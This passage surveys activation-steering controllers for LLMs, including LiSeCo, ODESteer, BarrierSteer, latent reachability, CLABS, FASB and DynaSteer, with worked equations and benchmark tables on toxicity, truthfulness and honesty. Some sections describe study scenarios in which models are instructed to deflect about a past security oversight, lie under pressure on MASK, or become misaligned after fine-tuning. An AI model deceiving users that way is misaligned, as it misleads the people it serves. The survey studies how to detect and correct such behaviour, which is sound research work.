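Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo), which Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) present in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, defines the region with a probe. The designer chooses $p$, the highest acceptable probability that the text belongs to an unwanted class. Let $w$ be the probe's weights, with signs chosen so that $w^\top x$ is higher for acceptable activations $x$. The probability of the unwanted class is then

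$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w^\top x}}, \qquad \text{which is at most } p \text{ exactly when} \qquad w^\top x \geq \log\!\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right).$$

The permitted region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. An activation on the wrong side needs its reading raised by $\log(1/p - 1) - w^\top x$, and the shortest edit that does this points along $w$. Adding $c\,w$ raises the reading by $c\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the edit is

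$$\theta = \frac{\log(1/p - 1) - w^\top x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

if the unwanted probability exceeds $p$, and zero otherwise.

If $p = 0.2$, $w^\top x = -1$ and $\lVert w \rVert = 2$, the unwanted probability starts at $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, above the limit of 0.2. The boundary is at $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so the reading $w^\top x$ has to rise by 2.39. Dividing by $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 4$ gives $c \approx 0.60$. The edit has length $0.60 \times 2 \approx 1.19$ and brings the probability to exactly 0.2. An activation with a reading of 2 has an unwanted probability of 0.12 and gets no edit, whereas a controller with a setpoint of 1.39 would push it back toward the boundary.

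Cheng and colleagues also solve the reverse problem, in which the designer limits the length of the edit and minimizes the unwanted probability. The best edit is then a vector of the maximum allowed length along $w$, regardless of the activation. This is ordinary open-loop steering, so the feedback in LiSeCo comes entirely from treating the probe's output as a constraint.

LiSeCo's original formulation covered all layers together, but real layers are too nonlinear for a closed-form solution, so LiSeCo solves each layer separately. The constraint still holds at every layer, but the total steering may be larger than necessary, because a slightly bigger edit at layer 10, for example, might have made several later edits unnecessary.

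In their 2024 experiment on toxicity, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on 30,000 labelled comments, with average accuracies of 86% to 90%. They then steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as the models continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The main results cover the 25 to 37 prompts per model that had led to toxic text without steering. With $p = 0.01$, LiSeCo made Llama-3-8B about as inoffensive as its instruction-tuned version. With $p = 0.1$, it increased the time per token by 8% to 17%.

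The probes' scores stayed below $p$, as the algebra requires, so the real test was an outside toxicity classifier. Lowering $p$ reduced the share of texts that the classifier labelled toxic, but that share was below $p$ only on Mistral-7B. The probes' scores correlated with the classifier's at 0.38 on Mistral, 0.20 on Llama and a statistically insignificant 0.06 on Pythia. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the quality of the probe limits how well the edit works.

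Mistral's toxicity result may be due to degraded text. In the paper's sample continuations, Mistral produced long rows of quotation marks at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.01$, which are non-toxic but meaningless. These samples come from one prompt, so they are weak evidence, but human ratings of naturalness also fell as $p$ got smaller, most visibly on Mistral.

### Going past the boundary

LiSeCo stops as soon as the activation is acceptable, which leaves the activation as close to the unwanted side as $p$ allows. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tests two rules on honesty that move the activation further. Both leave a token unchanged if its reading $\rho$ is above a boundary $m$. Below the boundary, the target rule moves the reading to a fixed value $s$, set by the readings of honest answers. The mirror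 rule adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)$ to the reading, which reflects it across the boundary when $\alpha = 1$. The table applies the rules to three readings, with $m = 5$, $s = 8$ and $\alpha = 1$.

| Reading before | Stop at the boundary | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 4.9 | 5 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The target rule moves a borderline token well past one that was acceptable from the start. The mirror rule barely moves borderline tokens, but it oddly gives the worst tokens the highest readings.

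In the test scenarios, the model had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the system prompt told it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. On Llama-3.3-70B, both rules and a fixed vector raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 points out of 100, as judged by another language model, with similar fluency. So keeping activations inside the region didn't clearly make the model more honest than a fixed vector did.

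Across Llama and Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed vector damaged general ability the most and the mirror rule the least. The target rule did noticeable damage only when steering Llama toward honesty. In long conversations, the fixed vector also led to much more repetition. These results fit the explanation by Eshraghi and colleagues that unnecessary pushes cause much of the damage to fluency.

### Barrier functions and ODESteer

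LiSeCo's boundary is flat, but acceptable activations may form a region of any shape. Control engineers describe such a region with a barrier function $b(x)$, which is zero or positive inside and negative outside. If an activation $x$ moves with velocity $v(x)$, $b$ changes at the rate $\nabla b(x)^\top v(x)$. As long as this rate is positive, an activation inside the region cannot leave, because leaving would require $b$ to fall below zero. Engineers call this property forward invariance.

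Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, use the barrier

$$b(x) = \log \frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the densities of activations from desired and undesired examples. An activation three times as common among desired examples has $b = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. If each group formed a round cloud of the same spread, the direction in which $b$ rises fastest would be the difference of means everywhere, so basic steering is a special case. ODESteer estimates $b$ by logistic regression on 8,000 random features built from products of activation entries, and the best direction then varies from place to place.

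The edit follows that direction according to the ordinary differential equation (ODE)

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\nabla b(x)}{\lVert \nabla b(x) \rVert}, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq T,$$

which ODESteer approximates with ten steps of length $T/10$, recomputing the direction each time. Adding a steering vector once is the same procedure with a single step.

A one-dimensional example shows why smaller steps could help. Let $b(x) = 1 - (x-2)^2$, so the permitted region runs from 1 to 3, and start at 0 with $T = 3.5$. A single step lands at 3.5, outside the region. Ten steps of 0.35 climb to the peak at 2, move back and forth around it, and finish at 2.1, inside the region.

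Zhao and colleagues tested ODESteer on TruthfulQA with two-fold cross-validation, using two fine-tuned Llama-2 models to judge truth and informativeness. These truthful-times-informative scores are percentages. The best rival is the highest-scoring of eight other steering methods for each model.

| Model | Unsteered | Best rival | ODESteer, one step | ODESteer, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.0 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
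| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 50.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 57.0 | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 68.6 | – | 70.7 |

The 5.7% improvement on TruthfulQA reported in the abstract matches ODESteer's average lead, in percentage points, over the best competing method. Its leads on individual models range from 2.1 to 9.5 points. Compared with no steering, ODESteer improved scores by 4.8 to 20.6 points. The side effects on Llama were modest. MMLU accuracy fell from 61.8% to 60.9%, the share of informative answers fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, and generation slowed by 7%.

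A single step gave about nine tenths of the gain on all three models where Zhao and colleagues tried it, so most of the benefit comes from the nonlinear barrier rather than from taking many small steps. They attribute this benefit to feedback, since the direction depends on the current activation, and point out that Inference-Time Intervention, which gets a constant direction from a linear barrier, scored only 54.4 on Llama. But a nonlinear barrier may also just give better directions on average. Averaging ODESteer's directions into a single fixed vector would test this. If that vector scored 60 on Llama, feedback would explain little of the gain.

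The invariance result also applies only during the edit, which takes place at one layer while the rest of the computation is paused. The variable $t$ measures progress through this edit, and the theorem does not cover what the next layer does after the edit ends at $T$. A rising barrier also need not reach zero, so the state may never enter the region, contrary to the proposition that Zhao and colleagues cite. For example, $-1 - e^{-t}$ always increases but stays below −1.

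ODESteer also edits every new token by the full amount, even if $b$ is already positive. It uses the region to choose the direction of an edit, not to decide whether the edit is needed.

### BarrierSteer

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply barrier functions from token to token, where staying inside a region means something for the answer. Their method, BarrierSteer, treats the change from the previous token's activation $x_{t-1}$ to the current one $x_t$ as a velocity. If the barrier is negative at $x_t$, the method looks for the velocity $u$ closest to the model's own that satisfies

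$$\nabla b(x_t)^\top u + \alpha\, b(x_t) \geq 0,$$

and replaces $x_t$ with $x_{t-1} + u$. The solution has a closed form, as LiSeCo's does.

Suppose the barrier is linear with a slope of 1, and its value fell from −1.5 at the previous token to −2 at this one. With $\alpha = 1$, the new velocity has to raise the value by 2, from −1.5 to 0.5, which puts the edited activation inside the region. With the default $\alpha = 0.01$, a rise of 0.02 is enough, so the value only reaches −1.48 and the activation is still far outside.

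The theorem behind BarrierSteer gives a weaker guarantee than LiSeCo does. An activation inside the permitted region stays there, and one outside approaches it at a rate set by $\alpha$. If the violation shrinks by 1% per token, halving it takes about 69 tokens. The theorem also assumes that activations change smoothly from one token to the next, which is doubtful because neighbouring tokens can be as different as "the" and "Paris".

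BarrierSteer can combine barriers $b_1, \dots, b_K$ for different kinds of harm into one:

$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(x)}.$$

If two barriers have values of 1 and 3 and $\kappa = 1$, $B$ is about 0.87. $B$ is never higher than the smallest individual value, so if $B$ is positive, every barrier's value is too. Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm on Qwen2-1.5B. Harmful responses fell from 22.8% to 4.7% on average with a single barrier and to 0.9% with all 14. A designer could similarly train a barrier for each kind of falsehood. This seems sensible because Ying and colleagues found specific truth directions better for steering than a general one.

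Raising the strength $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased refusals of harmless requests on Qwen2-1.5B from 29% to 74% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 55.7% to 40.5%. Even at the default strength, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from the original model's 24.9% to 13.0%. Accuracy didn't recover at a tenth of that strength, and several other activation edits showed the same drop, so the test set-up may be partly responsible.

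Labeling tokens for truthfulness would need more care than labeling them for safety. Tran and colleagues label every token of an unsafe response as unsafe. Labeling "The capital of Australia is Sydney" this way would mark the first five words as false, although the correct answer starts with the same words.

### Predicting a violation

All the methods above evaluate only the current activation. Once it has left the region, a bad continuation may already be unavoidable. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies a method that engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. The method starts from the set of failures and works backward to all the states that lead there, which form the backward reachable tube. For example, a car ten metres from a wall is inside the tube if it is going too fast to stop in time.

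Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety score that is zero or negative in a failure. The method scores each state by the worst moment still to come:

$$V(x_t) = \min_{s \geq t} \ell(x_s).$$

If the next five tokens will have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, then $V$ is already −0.2 at the first token, while a sensor that measures only the current score would read 0.4. The controller doesn't have the future scores, so Karnik and Bansal train a network to predict $V$ from the current activation. While the prediction stays above a threshold, the controller does nothing. Otherwise it tries small random edits and keeps the one with the highest predicted $V$.

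They used a classifier of offensive language as $\ell$. On prompts that had led to offensive text, steering made between 54% and 85% of the responses inoffensive across five models, compared with 17% to 48% for RE-Control. But the same classifier supplied the training scores and evaluated the results, whereas Cheng and colleagues had used a similar classifier only for evaluation. Responses also became less related to their prompts on all five models. In one example, the steered response avoided a violent hypothetical with a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

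Karnik and Bansal say the warning comes an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive word, but their table gives only the position of the first alarm, 7 to 12 tokens into the response, and not how much later the word would have come. On Llama2-7B, the monitor caught 98% of offensive responses and wrongly flagged 25% of harmless ones. If 14% of responses are offensive, as in one of their datasets, about six in ten alarms would be false. A controller with that many false alarms would often interfere with acceptable answers.

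Karnik and Bansal list misinformation among the harms they didn't test. Scoring an answer by its worst moment may suit misinformation, because one false claim can spoil a long answer. But it would also penalise an answer that states a myth in order to correct it. For example, "The Great Wall is visible from space" is false on its own but harmless when followed by "is a popular misconception". They also trained a version of $V$ on only the finished response's score, which would avoid this problem but gave later warnings.

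### What the guarantees cover

LiSeCo guarantees that, after the edit, the probe at that layer gives the unwanted class a probability of at most $p$. This would mean that at most a share $p$ of the answers are false only if the probe were calibrated on edited activations, and the self-reading problem gives reason to doubt that. Suppose a truth probe flags 100 answers, 60 of which are false, and LiSeCo edits them all with $p = 0.2$. If the edits don't change any words, the probe's probabilities now imply at most 20 false answers, but there are still 60.

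An edit can move an activation into the permitted region without correcting the model's answer. Suppose a model is about to name Australia's capital and scores "Sydney" 3 points higher than "Canberra". The probe puts the chance of a falsehood at 73%. The edit of length 1.19 lowers that to 20%, which brings the activation inside the permitted region. But it only narrows the gap between the two cities to 2 points, so "Sydney" is still the most likely answer.

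Something similar can happen in practice. When Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which books are still banned in France, the unsteered model named the Bible. With ODESteer, which increases the barrier's value at each new token, it replied "None" and cited freedom of speech. According to the reference answers, France bans very few books, so the steered answer is closer to the truth but still wrong. In a separate check, the barrier's value rose steadily for 100 activations from undesired TruthfulQA answers. However, the judge rated only 67% of Llama's steered answers as true.

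In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism that could produce such failures. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong verdicts on true and false statements and examined a truth probe at layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by weight in the probe and, separately, by influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

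They then removed equal-sized sets of features. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe shifted its reading by 24% but flipped only 6% of the answers. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers shifted the reading by just 5% but flipped 13% of the answers, and up to 27% with a larger set. A minimal edit is designed to change the probe's reading while changing the activations as little as possible, so it may well act mostly on features that hardly affect the answer.

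Changing the model's answers did not make it more truthful. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct, and accuracy did not improve from its initial 40%. Roy and colleagues' steering corrected no trivia answers, and they could not tell whether their direction was merely correlated with errors or their edit was badly tuned. Tiwari and colleagues show that the first explanation is plausible, though they studied a different model and task.

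BarrierSteer and latent reachability add assumptions about how activations change from token to token, and reachability also assumes that the model always picks its most likely token. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers and apply to activations, with no strict guarantee for the generated text.

A designer who wants to know how often steered answers are true has to measure it. One way is to generate answers at several values of $p$, have an independent grader check them, choose the best value, and then grade a fresh sample at that value. If 50 of 500 fresh answers are false, the rate of false answers to similar questions is probably between 8% and 13%, assuming the grader is reliable. This rate is an average over many questions, so it doesn't bound the risk for any single answer.

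## Deciding when to intervene during an answer

Most steering methods intervene at every token of an answer. A gate is a rule for deciding, at each token or sentence, whether to steer. The boundary rules of Herbster and colleagues are gates. A good gate should do less damage than constant steering. For truthfulness, it should also act before the model writes the false claim, which is harder.

### Why constant steering does harm

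*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan et al., 2025) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the United States. The answer "Washington, D.C." needs no correction, and "Paris" probably needs a stronger correction than "New York". A fixed vector shifts the activations by the same amount in all three cases, which risks harming fluency for no benefit when the answer is already right.

The displacement also accumulates, because later tokens draw on earlier ones. Eshraghi and colleagues approximate this with a linear model. If $\hat s_t$ is the standardised reading at token $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 for a steered token and 0 otherwise, then

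$$\hat s_{t+1} = \varphi\,\hat s_t + (1-\varphi)\,b + g\,m_t + \text{noise}.$$

The level at which readings settle without steering is $b$, the persistence $\varphi$ is the share of a deviation from $b$ that carries over to the next token, and $g$ is the effect of steering one token on the next reading. With $\varphi = 0.8$ and $g = 0.5$, steering a single token raises the next reading by 0.5, the one after by 0.4, and so on. Steering every token eventually raises the readings by $0.5/(1-0.8) = 2.5$, five times the rise in the next reading from steering a single token.

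Eshraghi and colleagues measured how much steering degrades answers to 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a test for chat assistants. Steering every token of Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity raised the perplexity of its answers from 23.0 to 41.2 and lowered the share of distinct word pairs from 91% to 68%. Steering a random half of the tokens gave a perplexity of 30.2 and 81% distinct pairs. Steering fewer tokens therefore avoids much of the damage, so a gate that chooses which tokens to steer has to beat one that steers equally often at random.

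### Gates without memory

The simplest gate steers a token only when its reading falls on the wrong side of a threshold. CAST, one of the methods that Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) compare in *GAPS*, works this way. Another, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS, 2025), uses a probe's output to set the steering strength between zero and full. On Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, both raised perplexity less than constant steering did at the same level of toxicity.

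Fereidouni and colleagues extend this idea to the individual entries of each activation vector. Their gate edits an entry only if its value is more typical of the undesired examples than of the desired ones and the entry reliably separates the two groups. Under a fixed limit on capability loss, DSAS alone lowered Gemma's toxicity rate from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the gates for individual entries lowered it to 0.48%. They tested reducing toxicity and removing topics such as football, but not improving truthfulness.

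A truthfulness gate could trigger steering only when a probe's result differs from the model's own output, instead of when the probe's reading is low. *Say What You Know* (2026) does this for models that process images as well as text. The approach fits the idea that steering can draw out knowledge the model has but does not use. A correction module trained only on disagreements could learn a shortcut, such as reversing every answer, so the method also trains on cases where the probe and the output agree.

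None of these gates stores earlier readings, so they cannot distinguish a brief dip in a good passage from a drift that has lasted several sentences.

### CLABS

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), the main method of Eshraghi and colleagues, adds a memory of the answer so far. At each token it takes five steps:

1. Read the activation along the steering direction and standardise the result to get $\hat s_t$.
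2. Compute the error from the setpoint, $e_t = s^* - \hat s_t$.
3. Update a running average of the error, $\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\, e_t$.
4. Compute the probability of steering, $p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$, cut off at 0 and 1.
5. Steer the token with probability $p_t$, always with the same vector.

The default settings are $\beta = 0.2$, $\kappa_p = 1$ and $\kappa_i = 0.2$. With this $\beta$, the running average covers roughly the last five tokens. If $p_0 = 0.1$ and the error jumps from 0 to 0.3, the average first moves to 0.06, so the probability of steering is $0.1 + 0.3 + 0.012 \approx 0.41$. If the error stays at 0.3, the average rises toward 0.3 and the probability toward 0.46, so the running average makes only a small difference at these gains.

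The designer also sets a budget, the share of tokens that the controller may steer. Eshraghi and colleagues tune $p_0$ on 100 held-out examples until the average steering rate matches the budget. They leave steering on during tuning because each push raises later readings and so reduces the need for more. The budget applies to the average over many texts, so the controller can still steer a bad answer more often than a good one. On new prompts, the actual rate stayed within 0.04 of the target.

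Unlike an ordinary integral term, the running average in CLABS gradually forgets past errors, so some error remains. In the linear model it is

$$e = \frac{N}{1 - \varphi + g(\kappa_p + \kappa_i)}, \qquad N = (1-\varphi)(s^* - b) - g\,p_0.$$

With a persistence of 0.8, a steering gain of 0.5, a proportional gain of 0.2 and $N = 0.1$, the error settles at $0.1/(0.2 + 0.1) \approx 0.33$ without the integral term. Adding an integral term with a gain of 0.4 lowers this to $0.1/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.20$.

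The smaller error comes from steering more often. For example, $N$ is 0.1 when the setpoint lies 1 above the unsteered level and $p_0 = 0.2$. The controller then steers 27% of the tokens without the integral term and 32% with it. In the linear model, the average reading depends only on how many tokens the controller steers, so any two gates with the same budget would have the same average error. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not predict which gate works best at a given budget. One gate can outperform another at the same budget only if some tokens respond to steering more than others.

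The CLABS paper also proves that the loop is stable if $g\kappa_p$ is no larger than $\varphi$ and $g\kappa_i$ is below a limit that depends on the memory. The proof assumes that $p_t$ stays strictly between 0 and 1, which is doubtful at the default gains. With $\kappa_p = 1$, the probability goes from 0 to 1 as the reading changes by one standard deviation. If the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, at most about 38% of them fall in a range that narrow. For the other tokens, the probability is either 0 or 1, so CLABS acts much like a threshold.

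Eshraghi and colleagues tested CLABS on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward less toxicity, more fear and more sadness, but not toward truthfulness. At the smallest budgets, CLABS and a threshold gate that used the same reading changed the text two to three times as much as random gating or gates that picked uncertain tokens. For fear and sadness, steering about half the tokens with CLABS had 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

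A separate experiment on Gemma shows how much each part contributes. Every version steered half the tokens.

| Basis for steering | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

The evidence for adding memory is modest. Most of the improvement over a constant probability comes from reading the current token. Memory adds another 0.03, which is about as much as each figure varied between runs (0.02 or 0.03). On AlpacaEval at the same budget, CLABS had slightly lower perplexity than the threshold gate (23.9 against 24.5), but both judges slightly preferred the threshold gate's answers.

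It may be weaker still for truthfulness, because a factual error often depends on a single name, whereas a text can become gloomier over a whole paragraph. After three tokens, the running average reflects only about half of a sudden error, and by then the model has usually written the name.

### Steering selected tokens toward honesty

The best evidence that gating works for something close to truthfulness comes from Herbster and colleagues. They fitted a logistic regression to activations from honest and evasive answers in 50 scenarios. The regression gives both the steering direction and the boundary used by the target and mirror rules, which edit only tokens on the dishonest side.

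The researchers tested the direction on MASK, the benchmark for lying under pressure, which they had not used to build the direction. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with MMLU accuracy at the same settings.

| Method | MASK honesty | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector on every token | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target rule | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror rule | 75.5% | 78.9% |

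The target rule was the most honest but also lost the most knowledge, about 16 points, although it is meant to leave good tokens unchanged. Herbster and colleagues found that on this model, the activations for ordinary exam questions lie near or below the honesty boundary. The target rule therefore treats them as dishonest and moves them a long way, while the mirror rule barely moves a token near the boundary. The mirror rule gained 22 points of honesty and lost about 3 points on MMLU, which looks like the better trade-off.

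The other model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, also became more honest on MASK, and the target rule preserved its general abilities. A designer who uses a gate should check how often it fires on neutral text in each model. The gates add almost no delay; Llama took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without them.

The direction also worked after further training had changed the model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which can cause emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. Honesty on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. With the direction from the original model, the target rule raised it to 79.4% and the mirror rule to 74.6%. Fine-tuning also raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, which steering only partly reversed. The target rule reduced the rate to 24.2% and the mirror rule to 20.8%.

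In the game Among Us, players called impostors have to lie to win. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised their opponents' win rate from about 49% to 95% with the target rule and 80% with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty rather than worse play, arguing that the gated methods cause no measurable loss of capability. But the target rule did reduce capability on this model, so the mirror rule's 80% is the more convincing figure.

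The MASK comparison on Llama covers only the three steering methods and the unsteered model. It doesn't include a random vector or a prompt asking for honesty as baselines, so it cannot show how much of the gain depends on this particular direction or whether prompting would work as well. MASK also tests honesty rather than truthfulness.

### Steering at uncertain points in reasoning

When a model works through a problem step by step, some steps leave it little choice and others could go several ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, steer only at the second kind. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

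$$H = -\sum_w p(w) \log p(w).$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06.

To test when an error can still be corrected, in one experiment the model continued solutions that had gone wrong, several times from different points. A point counted as recoverable if at least one continuation reached the right answer. In the first fifth of a solution, 62.9% of points were recoverable, compared with 24.9% in the last fifth. Where the model was most uncertain, 58.3% were recoverable, compared with at most 12.3% where it was confident. Early points may be recoverable because the model hasn't made its mistake yet, but a controller that acts early benefits from this too.

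They also found that probes on attention heads predicted whether the solution would be correct with about 55% accuracy at arbitrary tokens and 69% at the ends of sentences. Accuracy rose to about 78% when they grouped the sentences into clusters, which they interpret as different types of reasoning, and fitted one probe to each cluster. A token-level gate such as CLABS would have had a very weak signal on this task.

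Their method, DynaSteer, therefore works sentence by sentence:

1. Let the model write a sentence and compute the average entropy of its tokens.
2. Keep the sentence if its entropy is below the 80th percentile of the training data, or if the solution is past a set number of sentences.
3. Otherwise discard it and write a new one with steering.

If $r$ is the reading in one cluster, and $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings for correct reasoning there, the strength of the push is

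$$\eta = \alpha \tanh\!\left(\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mu_+ - r}{\sigma_+}\right)\right).$$

A reading above the mean gets no push. A reading one standard deviation below the mean gets 76% of the maximum push, $\alpha$, and a reading three standard deviations below gets almost all of $\alpha$.

The direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\bar z_+ - \bar z_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the two groups. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. With a plain difference of means, the push on correct reasoning was 39% as large as the push on wrong reasoning.

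On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, DynaSteer raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8% on Qwen3-1.7B, from 47.8% to 52.4% on Llama3.2-3B and from 84.0% to 86.2% on Qwen3-8B. Inference-Time Intervention, which steers every token, raised accuracy on the same models by 2.6, 0.6 and 0.2 points. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, tests something closer to factual truthfulness. DynaSteer raised Qwen3-8B's score on it from 37.4% to 55.4%, but a method that adapts its steering strength without rewriting sentences reached 54.6%.

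Limiting when to intervene mostly saved computation. Without the entropy test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.2% on MATH500, slightly more than with it, and without the limit on late steering it scored 74.0%. But rewriting sentences added an average of 107 tokens per problem with both in place, compared with 233 without the entropy test and 252 without the limit on late steering. The entropy test may add little accuracy because the strength formula already leaves sentences with good readings alone. Editing token by token instead of sentence by sentence lowered accuracy to 71.8%.

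In this work, a solution counts as true if it ends in the right answer, even if some of its steps are false. In one published example, the problem is to find how many integers $k$ from −500 to 500 give the equation $\log(kx) = 2\log(x+2)$ exactly one real solution. The steered model correctly answers 501, but its working includes the false claim that there is exactly one solution when $k$ is between 4 and 8. There is none in that range, and counting 5, 6 and 7 would have given 504.

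### Delay and backtracking

A probe may detect an error too late for steering to prevent it. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, the probe may give a low reading only at "Sydney", and steering later tokens cannot remove that word.

Some sensors add their own delay. The entropy of the next token is known only after the last layer, too late to guide an edit at a middle layer in the same pass. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore had to base their entropy gates on the previous token's entropy. CLABS avoids this lag because it reads and edits the same layer, but it still cannot change tokens already generated.

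Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), a method from Cheng, Gan and colleagues, averages the outputs of probes on 24 attention heads after each token to estimate the probability $p$ that the answer has gone wrong. If $p$ exceeds a threshold, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and the model continues from there, steered with strength $\alpha p$. With $\alpha = 60$ and a threshold of 0.4, an estimate of 0.7 gives a steering strength of 42, while an estimate of 0.35 leads to no steering.

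They tested several versions on TruthfulQA with LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The scores are truthful-times-informative percentages.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.50 |
| Same push on every answer | 76.11 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.55 |
| Steering after detection, without backtracking | 62.11 |
| FASB | 80.56 |

Steering after detection was worse than not steering. Steering abruptly mid-sentence may produce muddled answers, or the settings may have suited only the version with backtracking. Either way, the 18-point difference between the last two rows is strong evidence that delay matters. The score for deciding from the question alone suggests that the words of the answer carry useful information that isn't available before the answer starts.

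FASB raised the share of true answers from 66.8% to 93.9%, but it also made the model more cautious, and the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 85.8%. Scaling the push to the estimated error did not improve the combined score, since a constant push on the flagged answers scored 82.08. Steering along the difference of means instead of the probes' weights scored higher still, at 83.94.

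It is less clear whether FASB detects when an answer goes wrong. TruthfulQA answers are short, so going back ten tokens often means starting again. The gate may also fire very early. Probes applied only to the question mostly give a probability of truth between 0.3 and 0.5. This means an error probability of 0.5 to 0.7, which is at or above the thresholds, which were between 0.4 and 0.5. If the probabilities are similar after the first few words, FASB would restart most answers almost immediately, and the results would mainly show the benefit of steering from the beginning. A log of where the gate fired would show whether this happens.

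Backtracking also gives the model a second attempt, which could help even without steering. A fair test would delete the same tokens and let the model sample new ones without steering. Wang and colleagues did not include this control in their ablations of DynaSteer either.

A controller can also act before the answer begins. In the tests by Herbster and colleagues where the system prompt told Llama to deflect, the unsteered model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty. Applying the target rule only to the tokens of the answer raised this to 42, while applying it to the prompt as well raised it to 77. About two thirds of the gain depended on editing the prompt's activations, probably because these edits weaken the instruction to deceive before the model starts to answer. The fixed vector showed a similar pattern. Editing the prompt's activations may help less with factual errors, where the prompt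 usually contains no such instruction.

Backtracking works only on text that the user has not yet seen, so a chat service would have to hold some back. FASB needs only ten tokens held back, a delay of about 0.2 seconds at the 47 tokens per second that Skifstad and colleagues measured for unsteered Llama-3-8B. DynaSteer needs a whole sentence. Neither method can remove a false premise from the first paragraph if the readings don't drop until the third.

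## Results on tests of truthfulness

Skifstad and colleagues made the broadest comparison of controllers on truthfulness, testing fixed vectors, PID rules, ODESteer and A-LQR on the same models and TruthfulQA questions. Results from different papers are hard to combine because the unsteered models' scores differ so much. Without steering, the LLaMA-7B that Li and colleagues used scored 30.5%, and the LLaMA2-7B-Chat used to test FASB scored 66.5%.

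### The comparison by Skifstad and colleagues

The models answered TruthfulQA's open-ended questions in at most 50 tokens. Two copies of Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on TruthfulQA, judged each answer, one for truth and the other for informativeness. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method, including the baselines, for the best score on the main measure, but kept A-LQR's cost weights from the toxicity experiments.

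The table gives the truthful-times-informative score, with MMLU accuracy in brackets, both in percent. The fixed vector is Activation Addition, ITI is Inference-Time Intervention, and PID-AcT is a version of PID Steering.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector | ITI | PID-AcT | Setpoint-PID | ODESteer | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2 (29.6) | 33.3 (25.3) | 45.8 (34.3) | 48.2 (32.9) | 58.1 (31.3) | 51.3 (26.9) | 58.0 (29.8) |
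| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 (51.9) | 59.0 (35.3) | 47.5 (54.0) | 58.1* (53.2) | 58.3 (50.8) | 63.5 (52.9) | 67.8 (48.8) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.6 (67.8) | 48.6 (49.2) | 43.9 (67.8) | 48.5 (67.0) | 52.1 (63.6) | 60.0 (65.1) | 60.6 (65.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 (64.7) | 59.1 (46.6) | 53.2 (67.2) | 58.1* (66.4) | 63.0 (64.4) | 62.4 (59.6) | 63.6 (65.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5 (71.7) | 49.1 (57.0) | 40.1 (72.7) | 44.7 (72.3) | 60.2 (70.1) | 58.9 (70.6) | 63.8 (70.1) |
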